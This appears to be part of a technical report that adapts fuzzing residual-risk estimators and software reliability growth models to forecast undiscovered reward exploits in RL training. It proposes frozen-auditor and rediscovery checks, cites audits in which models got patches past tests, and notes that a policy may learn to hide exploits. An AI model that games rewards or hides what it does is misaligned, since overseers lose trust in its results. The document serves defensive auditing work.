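The simplest fuzzers, called *blackbox* fuzzers, generate inputs at random and ignore the results. A *greybox* fuzzer tracks which parts of the program each input reaches. If an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it as a seed and makes small random changes to it later, since similar inputs may reach more new code.

This feedback makes fuzzing more effective but breaks the assumption of constant probabilities, causing an error called *adaptive bias*. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators for blackbox fuzzing substantially understate the risk in a greybox campaign, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the campaign continues. An engineer who stopped when the estimate fell below an acceptable level might need to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer to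 actually reach that level.

A short derivation, not in their paper, shows how large this error could be for a policy that improves during training. As before, let $c(t)$ multiply every exploit's base rate $\phi_i$, and let $C(t)$ be its cumulative value. If nobody patches the exploits and training does not reinforce them, the Good–Turing estimate averages $\frac{C(t)}{t}\sum_i\phi_ie^{-\phi_iC(t)}$, while the true intensity is $c(t)\sum_i\phi_ie^{-\phi_iC(t)}$. Dividing gives

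$$\frac{\text{true intensity}}{\text{Good–Turing estimate}}=\frac{c(t)}{C(t)/t}.$$

The estimate is off by a factor equal to the policy's current ability divided by its average ability so far. If ability doubles every 100,000 rollouts, the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.8 after 200,000 rollouts and 6.9 after a million. If exploration narrows and $c(t)$ falls, the estimate is too high.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes and tests two types of correction that Böhme and colleagues introduced. Both use the fact that a greybox fuzzer changes its behaviour only when it adds a seed, so between additions it acts like a blackbox fuzzer. The *Reset* estimator counts only items seen once since a recent addition. The *Mean Local* estimator keeps a separate record for each seed, estimates the chance that changing that seed will reach new code, and averages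 these estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer chooses each seed.

### One event, many discoveries

Lee and Böhme also address a problem that affects even blackbox fuzzing. A single input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code, because reaching one piece leads automatically to the next. In their example, the hundredth input takes a rare path through a program and raises the number of code elements seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate then jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

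The proposed solution is to count the inputs that reached at least one such element, rather than the elements. In the example, 3 of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate is 0.03. This resembles Ozment's suggestion to model detection events, and it would matter for exploits too. A rollout that reveals a leak affecting 519 tasks should count as one discovery, or it will wrongly inflate the estimated rate of new discoveries.

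In tests of blackbox fuzzing on eight programs, the new estimator's median error was about a fifth of the Good–Turing estimator's. The difference was largest for the database SQLite. For one target probability of reaching new code, fuzzing should have stopped after 6.4 minutes. The new estimator would have stopped it after 7.2 minutes, and Good–Turing after almost six hours.

Estimating the chance of finding a bug was much harder. On four programs with known bugs, the new estimator's average error was between 38 and 348 times the true chance. Good–Turing did worse, with errors of 124 to 3,557 times. Both methods measure the chance of reaching new code, and most new code contains no bug that the fuzzer will trigger. For the same reason, a builder who counted every new strategy a policy tried, instead of counting exploits, would overestimate the danger.

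The estimates for greybox fuzzing were also poor. Lee and Böhme report the average errors over the eight programs as powers of ten, which the table converts into typical ratios.

| Estimator | Average error in powers of ten | Typical estimate compared with the observed value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | −3.42 | About 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local | +1.85 | About 70 times too high |
| Mean Local, allowing for dependency | +1.52 | About 33 times too high |

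The new version of Mean Local gave an estimate a little over twice the observed value for SQLite, but almost 700 times the observed value for another program. One cause is that the fuzzer keeps adding untried seeds. The estimator has no data for them, so it assigns each a high default chance of success. A policy in training would create a similar problem at every update, because nobody has yet observed how the updated policy behaves.

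### Forecasting further ahead

Liyanage and colleagues tried to predict how quickly a greybox fuzzer would reach new code, which is closer to what a growth model does. Their method removes the adaptive bias from short stretches of a campaign and then extends the trend across them.

They first divided each campaign into 15-minute intervals and recorded which basic blocks (short runs of code without branches) the fuzzer reached in each. They then took many overlapping stretches of the campaign and shuffled the intervals within each. Shuffling preserves how often the fuzzer reached each block but erases any improvement over time, so each shuffled stretch resembles a blackbox campaign with the average behaviour of the original stretch. From each shuffled stretch, they estimated the rate at which the fuzzer was reaching new blocks. Plotted against time on logarithmic axes, these rates fell roughly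 on a straight line, which they extended to forecast later rates.

A longer stretch contains more data, but the fuzzer also changes more during it. A builder would face the same tradeoff when deciding how many training steps to combine in one estimate.

Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model also approaches a straight line on such a plot, with a slope of −1, while a Goel–Okumoto curve bends downwards ever more steeply. Nobody has tested whether exploit discovery follows the pattern that Liyanage and colleagues found in fuzzing, but if it does, a Goel–Okumoto forecast would eventually be too optimistic, predicting too few new exploits.

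They ran 30 one-week campaigns on each of five programs and compared their method with an existing one from ecology, which assumes constant probabilities. The forecasts covered a further period of between half and three times the length of the campaign so far. On four of the programs, the new method's error was at least ten times lower. The older method tended to predict too little new code on these four, as one would expect if the fuzzer was improving. On the fifth, `readelf`, which displays the contents of program files, the two methods usually performed about equally well.

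There is less evidence for the longest horizon than the headline result suggests. Since each campaign lasted 168 hours, the researchers could test forecasts that looked ahead by three times the time already elapsed only from 25 and 37.5 hours. From 100 hours onwards, they could look ahead by no more than three-quarters of the elapsed time. The study therefore supports forecasts of a few days made after one or two days of fuzzing, but not forecasts of three weeks made from a week of data.

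A second test measured how well the methods predicted when the rate of new code would fall below a chosen threshold, a forecast a builder might use to decide when to stop auditing. The new method was significantly better on three of the five programs. But at the predicted time, the actual rate was typically still 1.4 to 2.4 times the threshold, depending on the program, so stopping then would have been too early.

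These errors are much smaller than those Lee and Böhme found for greybox fuzzing, but the two studies measured different things. Liyanage and colleagues predicted the number of new blocks per 15-minute interval and smoothed the observed rates because many intervals produced nothing new. Lee and Böhme estimated the chance that the next input would reach new code.

A builder would also have far less data. Four of the five programs contained between about 6,000 and 28,000 basic blocks, and the smallest had 700. With 36 exploits, most short stretches of the log would contain one discovery or none, so a line fitted to the estimates could have almost any slope.

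### Estimating what the fuzzer can reach

The fuzzing equivalent of the total number of exploits is *reachable coverage*, the amount of code a fuzzer could reach if it ran forever. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) estimate this total statistically because no general method can decide whether a particular piece of code is reachable. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations have shown existing estimators tend to underestimate the total. In earlier work, fuzzers were still reaching new code in almost all the real programs after seven days.

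One proposed remedy is to wait until the number of code elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. The hypothesis is that feedback has little further effect by then, so the estimate of the total becomes reliable. If all elements are equally likely, the number seen once is at least as large as the number not yet seen from that point on. In the running example with 48 equally likely exploits and no patching, the two counts would be equal on average after about 289,000 rollouts, with 13 exploits seen once, 13 seen twice and 6.5 undiscovered.

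The rule can fail badly when some exploits are much harder to find than others. In the earlier example, ten exploits each appear once in 10,000 rollouts and ten each appear once in a million. The expected numbers seen once and twice become equal after about 22,000 rollouts, at 2.7 each. About 11 of the 20 exploits would still be undiscovered, four times as many as the rule suggests. Attanayake and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct programs that break the rule, but the approach assumes that such programs are rare.

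They have designed two experiments to test the rule, and published the design before the results. The first runs the same fuzzer with and without feedback on the same programs. If feedback causes the bias and its effect has faded, the two estimates of the total should agree. The second uses artificial programs in which the researchers know exactly how much code is reachable. Researchers could apply both ideas to reward exploits by comparing a policy in training with a frozen copy, and by planting a known number of exploits in an environment to see whether an estimator recovers the total.

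### How a policy's updates differ from a fuzzer's feedback

A fuzzer and a policy both use past results to decide what to try next, but in almost opposite ways. A greybox fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code, which steers it away from code it has already covered. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earned reward, including exploits already found. In fuzzing, this adaptive bias has mostly made estimates of future discoveries too low. In reinforcement learning, it could make them too low while the policy is gaining skill and too high once the policy has settled on one exploit.

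It is also easier to see when a fuzzer changes and what changed. Because each new seed is a separate file and the rules for altering seeds stay the same, the Mean Local estimator can keep a record for each seed. A policy update changes the weights that produce every action, so one update can affect the chance of finding every exploit. A builder can still treat the rollouts from a single update as a sample from a fixed policy, but cannot divide the policy into parts and measure each one.

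The most important difference is that training can give a policy new skills that bring further exploits within reach, so even a perfect estimate of what the policy could find at step 100 might be far below what it could find at step 1,000. A fuzzer's growing collection of seeds does not give it new ways of altering them. Attanayake and colleagues assume that a fuzzer would eventually reach the same code with or without feedback, and that feedback only gets it there sooner.

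## Models and measurements that allow for a changing tester

A builder cannot tell from a discovery curve alone whether the pool of exploits is emptying or the policy has changed, and so needs other evidence about the policy. Software testers change too, so software engineers have developed several models that can use such evidence. Kuo, Huang and Lyu (2001), in *Framework for Modeling Software Reliability, Using Various Testing-Efforts and Fault-Detection Rates*, estimated how the fault detection rate changed over time in 14 sets of test data. The rate rose in five, was level or falling in six, and looked constant in only three.

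### Effective exposure

The simplest correction changes the unit of exposure. Let $c(t)$ again be a factor that multiplies every exploit's rate, starting at 1, and let $C(t)$ be its running total. If the exploits are otherwise equally easy to find, then

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=b\,c(t)\,\bigl(a-m(t)\bigr),\qquad m(t)=a\left(1-e^{-bC(t)}\right).$$

This model is the Goel–Okumoto curve with $C(t)$ in place of $t$. $C(t)$ is the *effective exposure*, the number of rollouts, each weighted by how good the policy was at finding exploits at the time. Once the policy is twice as good as it was at the start, another 100,000 rollouts add 200,000 to the effective exposure.

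Testing-effort models, which Kuo and colleagues trace to work by Yamada and others in 1986, replace calendar time with cumulative effort, such as staff time, test cases or processor hours. Kuo and colleagues also let the detection rate per unit of effort change, and a count of rollouts cannot capture that change.

Allowing for both effort and a changing rate helped on real software. In a command-and-control system from which nine testers removed 136 faults, every version of the new model passed a goodness-of-fit test, and the older models did not. On a database application, the new model's forecasts of the final fault count approached the true number faster than the Goel–Okumoto model's did. But no single shape for the rate fitted best on all three data sets. Kuo and colleagues also noticed that the model estimated fewer initial faults when the fitted rate rose more over time, so an analyst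 who assumes the wrong trend will misestimate the number of initial faults.

Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, fitted a curve of the same form to the first 14 days of a 21-day IBM record, which contained 30 failures. The fitted per-fault rate more than tripled over the 14 days, and the estimated total was 99. The model predicted 19.1 failures in the last seven days, and 16 occurred, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

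The forecast was good, but it is weak evidence for the total of 99. Huynh forced two parameters of the changing rate to be equal, as the original version of the model requires, on three software records. This changed the forecasts by more than 5 percent in 17 of 18 comparisons. Huynh also simulated 1,000 records from known curves, many of them deliberately difficult, and the fitted curve had the wrong number of bends in 355.

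### Covariates, coverage and change points

Other models describe the change in testing differently and need different data.

| Model | What changes the discovery rate | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing effort | The amount of work done | Effort in each interval |
| Covariate | Measured features of the testing | Those measurements for each interval, including the one to be forecast |
| Coverage | Tests reach new parts of the program | The share of possible fault sites reached so far |
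| Change point | A sudden event, such as a new test team | Several intervals after the event, and preferably its date |

A *covariate* is a measurement recorded alongside the finds. Li, Dohi and Okamura, in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Proportional Intensity-based Software Reliability Models with Covariates*, multiply the intensity in each interval by $e^{\beta x}$, where $x$ is the measurement and the fit determines $\beta$. If $m_0$ is an ordinary growth curve, the expected number of finds after $k$ intervals is

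$$m(t_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{\beta x_i}\,\bigl[m_0(t_i)-m_0(t_{i-1})\bigr].$$

The formula above differs from effective exposure in a way that matters when the pool is small. Take the pool of 48 exploits from which testing reveals 24 and then 12, and suppose the discovery rate doubles in the first interval only. With effective exposure, the policy finds 36 exploits in the first interval and 6 in the second, because faster discovery leaves fewer to find. The formula gives 48 and then 12, a total of 60 finds from a pool of 48.

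Li and colleagues tested their models on four software records with between 38 and 136 faults, using processor time and two measures of the work spent identifying failures as covariates. They report a better fit on all four, but in their table the model without covariates scores better on one record by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Covariate models had the lowest forecast error in all eight tests, but Li and colleagues chose the best model after seeing the errors. They could choose among up to 539 combinations of curve, covariates and assumptions about the future, compared with 11 ordinary curves, so some of the advantage is probably luck.

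Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues applied covariates to security testing in *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*. They found 43 vulnerabilities in a deliberately insecure web shop over eight intervals of about five hours, and recorded how long they spent on manual inspection and on each of two scanning tools. Their model applies the covariates to each remaining vulnerability's chance of discovery, so it accounts for the falling number left to find. They fitted it to the first seven intervals and forecast the eighth, in which they found three vulnerabilities.

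A standard logistic model that treated all intervals as equally long had a squared forecast error of 5.60. Using the recorded time on the three activities instead cut this to 1.78. The best of the eight covariate models reached 0.09, but only three had errors below 1.78, and one did worse than the model with equal intervals. These errors come from a single forecast of three finds, which is too little evidence to decide which covariate model to trust.

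The covariates may also partly reflect the number of vulnerabilities found. Sorrentino and colleagues timed manual inspection by repeating the steps that led to each vulnerability, so an interval with more discoveries would tend to show more inspection time. Using average reward as a covariate could cause the same problem, since a new exploit raises the reward. Benchmark scores from separate, well-checked tasks would be safer.

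Coverage-based models assume that faults are spread evenly over the places where they could occur. In *Unification of Finite Failure Non-Homogeneous Poisson Process Models through Test Coverage*, Gokhale, Philip and colleagues define coverage $v(t)$ as the share of those places that testing has reached. The expected number of faults found by time $t$ is $a\,v(t)$, where $a$ is the expected total number of faults, and the rate per remaining fault is $v'(t)/(1-v(t))$. If $v(t)=1-e^{-bt}$, this is the Goel–Okumoto model.

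Coverage can also level off below 1, which suits exploits that a policy never comes close to using. Suppose testing would eventually reveal 48 exploits in total, but the policy reaches only 60 percent of the places where exploits could be. If exploits are evenly spread, the environment contains 80, and 32 are in places the policy does not reach. Listing these places is difficult. They might include tools, files, network routes and branches of the grader, and exploits are unlikely to be spread evenly among them. Pai also objects that the model makes the per-fault rate depend on coverage alone.

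Gokhale and colleagues tried several coverage curves on four software records, and a different curve fitted best on each. But they fitted the curves to the failure times and did not measure coverage directly. Their results show that the formula is flexible, but they do not show that measuring coverage improves a forecast.

*Change-point* models allow the detection rate to jump. Fu, Ryu and Kim, in *MuSRGM*, attribute such jumps to changes in testing staff or procedure, and Huang, in *Performance analysis of software reliability growth models with testing-effort and change-point*, combines them with testing effort. If the per-exploit rate is $b_1$ until exposure $\tau$ and $b_2$ afterwards, then for $t>\tau$

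$$m(t)=a\left(1-e^{-b_1\tau-b_2(t-\tau)}\right).$$

Suppose a policy finds 24, 24 and 12 exploits in three successive intervals of 100,000 rollouts, and gains network access after the first interval. If the discovery rate per remaining exploit stays constant after the change, the last two counts imply that 48 exploits remained when it happened. The original pool was therefore 72, 12 exploits are left, and the rate rose by a factor of about 1.7. The first two counts alone would not be enough to estimate these values. A policy that improves with every update has no single change point, so this model is better suited to known events such as new tools or a longer time limit.

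Another way to handle change is to fit only recent data. Pritchard, Mitra and Nagaraju (2024), in *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction*, fitted straight lines to successive windows of the data and extrapolated their slopes and intercepts. On a record of 104 failures with an apparent change of slope, the method's mean squared forecast error was 0.85, against 15.8 for Goel–Okumoto. On a second record, Goel–Okumoto had the lower error, 2.7 against 5.9. The method was also very sensitive to window length. On the first record, shortening the window from nine failures to eight raised the error from 0.85 to 14.2.

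### Twenty-four finds, then twenty-four more

Effective exposure can change the interpretation of a curve that shows no slowdown. Suppose the first 100,000 rollouts reveal 24 exploits and the next 100,000 reveal 24 more. The Goel–Okumoto model has no finite estimate for equal counts. But suppose separate evidence shows that every per-exploit rate was about 1.41 times as high in the second interval as in the first. In units of 100,000 first-interval rollouts, the effective exposure is 1 after the first interval and 2.41 after the second, so

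$$24=a\,(1-e^{-b}),\qquad 48=a\,(1-e^{-2.41\,b}).$$

The solution is a pool of 96. The policy found a quarter of the 96 in the first interval and a third of the remaining 72 in the second, which leaves 48. It should find about 21 of those in the next 100,000 rollouts if the rates rise by the same factor again, or 16 if they stay at their current level.

The table shows how the answer depends on the factor.

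| Rise in rates between intervals | Pool | Remaining | Next 100,000, same rise again | Next 100,000, no further rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No finite estimate | No finite estimate | 24 | 24 |
| 1.1 times | 276 | 228 | 24 | 22 |
| 1.2 times | 157 | 109 | 23 | 20 |
| 1.41 times | 96 | 48 | 21 | 16 |
| 1.6 times | 78 | 30 | 18 | 13 |
| 2 times | 63 | 15 | 13 | 9 |

If a builder measures the factor as 1.2 when it is really 1.6, the estimated residual count will be more than three times the true value, but the forecast for the next interval will be only about a quarter to a half too high. Chance adds further uncertainty, so even if the factor were known to be exactly 1.41, a 95 percent interval for the pool would run from about 56 to infinity.

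### Measuring the policy's improvement

The factor has to come from outside the discovery curve. A capability benchmark is the easiest source, since developers often run benchmarks on training checkpoints anyway. There is some reason to expect benchmark scores to be linked to the ability to find exploits. In the three Sonnet 5.5 runs in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, the model got at least one patch past the tests on 39 tasks, and 35 of those tasks were hackable, so whether it could hack a task depended mostly on whether it could pass the tests at all.

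No published formula converts a benchmark score into a rate of exploit discovery. If a score rises from 40 to 56 percent, a factor of 1.4, the discovery rate could have doubled, or it could have fallen because the policy can solve more tasks without exploits. Kuo and colleagues suggest estimating detection rates from earlier releases or similar projects. A builder could similarly compare benchmark scores with discovery rates in earlier training runs, if the logs contain both.

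A more direct measurement is how long successive checkpoints take to rediscover known exploits. The builder would keep an unpatched copy of the environment, run a frozen checkpoint from the middle of each interval in that copy, and count how often each checkpoint uses the known exploits. If a later checkpoint uses them 1.41 times as often per rollout as an earlier one, its average wait is shorter by a factor of 1.41. Nobody appears to have used this method to correct a discovery curve, so what follows is a proposal.

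The measurement could take many rollouts. With 24 uses by the earlier checkpoint and a measured factor of 1.41, a rough 95 percent interval for the true factor runs from about 0.8 to 2.5, which includes 1, or no improvement. Reducing the error to about 10 percent would take roughly 850 uses by each checkpoint. In the example with 96 equally easy exploits, each turns up about once in 348,000 rollouts at first, so 24 known ones together produce one use every 14,500 rollouts. At that rate, 850 uses would take 12 million rollouts, about 60 times as many as the training run has used so far. Real known exploits are probably easier than average, which would reduce the number of rollouts needed.

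Training can also distort the comparison. If the policy earned reward from an exploit before the patch, a later checkpoint may use it more often because of that reward, not because it has become better at finding exploits in general. If later rollouts tried the patched route and failed, the policy may instead have learned to avoid it. A builder could reduce both effects by keeping some environments with known exploits out of training and using them only for this test.

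### What known exploits cannot show

Even a perfect measurement of how much a tester has improved on known exploits may give the wrong improvement factor for undiscovered ones. Suppose attempts at a typical known exploit already succeed 80 percent of the time. Better skill can raise that only to 100 percent, a factor of 1.25. Over the same period, the success rate on an undiscovered exploit could rise from 1 percent to 10 percent, a factor of ten. A measurement on known exploits would then understate the improvement on undiscovered ones, which matters most.

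A common factor also doesn't account for exploits that were previously out of reach. The counts of 24 and 24 could come from 48 exploits with a constant discovery rate, plus another 24 that came within reach after the first interval. In each interval the policy finds half of the reachable exploits it hasn't yet found. That gives 24 finds in the first interval and 12 from each group in the second. No known exploit has become easier to find, so the rediscovery test would correctly give a factor of 1. With that factor and equal counts, the model would estimate a very large pool and predict another 24 finds. But only 24 exploits remain, and the policy should find 12 of them in the next interval unless more come within reach.

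The rediscovery factor is therefore most useful when skill improves gradually across many exploits. When the policy learns something qualitatively new, such as how to search a repository's history, a builder would do better to test for that skill directly and treat its appearance as a change point.

### A frozen auditor

Another approach is to measure with a *frozen auditor* instead of the changing policy. This is an exploit-seeking model whose weights, prompt and budget stay the same across audits. It attacks the current environment at regular intervals, and the builder patches the exploits it finds. Each remaining exploit keeps roughly the same chance of being found by that auditor, so a fall in the number it finds is evidence that fewer remain within its reach.

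The detector and the rule for counting exploits would also have to stay fixed. The auditor should not see a list of earlier finds, because the list could help it search better each time. A model hosted by its developer may be altered or withdrawn, so a model with open weights is safer. Repeated audits need not be expensive. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, three rounds of attacks on 49 tasks cost about $10 in model calls.

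A frozen auditor could help to interpret the counts of 24 and 24. Suppose it finds 12 exploits and then 6 over the same two intervals. Fitting a curve to its counts gives an estimate of 24 exploits in total, with 6 left. If the environment had so many exploits that removals hardly mattered, the auditor should not have slowed down either, unless it can reach only a small fraction of them. Its slowdown is therefore evidence that the policy changed, though weak evidence with only 18 finds.

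The estimate of 6 covers only exploits that this auditor can find. A stronger model may find others, as Sonnet 5.5 did after Sonnet 4, and the policy itself may too.

Some tests do not depend on a model's ability. The same audit, for example, tested scientific graders with results corrupted by fixed rules, such as rescaling values or shuffling rows. Such a test stays equally strong however long training lasts, but it finds only graders that accept those kinds of wrong answers.

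### Stronger auditors and stated scenarios

Running auditors of several strengths would give some idea of what a more capable policy might find. If the policy is currently about as capable as a weaker auditor, then later in training it may discover the exploits that only a stronger auditor finds. This is a rough guide, because two models can differ in what they try as well as in how capable they are.

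A builder without a model stronger than the policy in training might instead give an existing auditor more information. When Sonnet 5.5 attacked Terminal-Bench 4.1, it found hacks on 2 of 62 tasks, and only after reading the code that checks the answers. A later policy might discover the same weaknesses by trial and error. No one has tested whether extra information is a good substitute for extra ability.

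Since nobody knows how fast the policy will improve, a builder can make a separate forecast for each of several assumed rates. Li and colleagues also had to make assumptions, because their models need future values of the covariates. They considered values known from a plan, values that stay the same, and values predicted from past trends. Assuming no change gave the lowest error in five of their eight tests, so it is a reasonable default for a short forecast.

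The table applies this idea to the pool of 96, with 48 exploits left.

| Scenario for the next 100,000 rollouts | Expected finds |
|---|---|
| Rates fall back to their first-interval level | 12 |
| Rates stay the same | 16 |
| Rates rise by another factor of 1.41 | 21 |
| Rates rise by 1.41 and 24 more exploits come within reach | 31 |

These figures are conditional forecasts, and the table gives no probabilities for the scenarios. Before the interval begins, the builder should write down the scenarios and the benchmark or rediscovery result that would show which one occurred. Otherwise the builder could explain almost any count afterwards by choosing the scenario that fits it.

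### A procedure for monitoring a run

These models and measurements suggest a procedure for monitoring discovery during training. Nobody appears to have tested it on reward exploits.

1. Fix the definition of one exploit, and record the versions of the environment, detector and task mix.
2. Fit several models to the finds since the last known change, including Goel–Okumoto, the logarithmic model and, if there is a measured factor, an effective-exposure model.
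3. Write down each model's forecast for the next interval only, with a range that allows for chance.
4. Run the interval, wait for the backlog of unconfirmed finds to clear, and count the new exploits.
5. Score every model on the result. If the count is well above all the forecasts, look for a change in the policy or the environment before refitting.

The size of the excess that should trigger an investigation depends on how many false alarms the builder can tolerate. In the running example, with 24 finds followed by 12, Goel–Okumoto predicts 6 and the logarithmic model predicts 8. If 8 were exactly right, 15 or more finds would occur about 2 percent of the time. But constant rates allow an expected count as high as 12, and 15 or more finds would then occur 23 percent of the time.

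A stricter rule compares the new count only with the previous one. If the discovery rate had not risen, the later interval would contain 24 or more of the 36 finds in both intervals at most about 3 percent of the time. The threshold after an interval with 12 finds is therefore 24. This rule requires no fitted model, but it would miss many real changes. If 24 exploits came within reach at the start of the interval, the expected count would be 18. The count would reach 15 about 79 percent of the time, but it would reach 24 only 10 percent of the time. If 60 exploits came within reach, the expected count would be 36, and the count would almost always reach both thresholds. A builder could investigate when the count reaches the lower threshold and stop using the current fit when it reaches the higher one.

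If more exploits turn up than the curve predicts, the builder should first check the log for changes such as a new detector, added tasks or a patch that closed a popular exploit. The builder can then run the frozen auditor on the current environment. If the auditor also finds more exploits than its own curve predicts, the environment has probably changed. The builder can also run the latest checkpoint on the unpatched copy of the environment. If it rediscovers known exploits faster than the previous checkpoint did, the policy has probably improved. If neither test shows a change, the policy may have gained a new skill, or the excess may be due to chance.

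Once the cause is clear, the builder can restart the fit from the date of the change. This discards data, so the next forecast will be less certain. Trying several starting points and keeping the best fit would be worse, given how much Pritchard and colleagues' results changed when the window was one failure shorter.

A count far below the forecasts needs the same checks. The pool may have emptied faster than expected, but the policy may also have settled on one exploit or learned to hide what it does. If the frozen auditor is still finding exploits at its usual rate, the builder should not reduce the number of audits.
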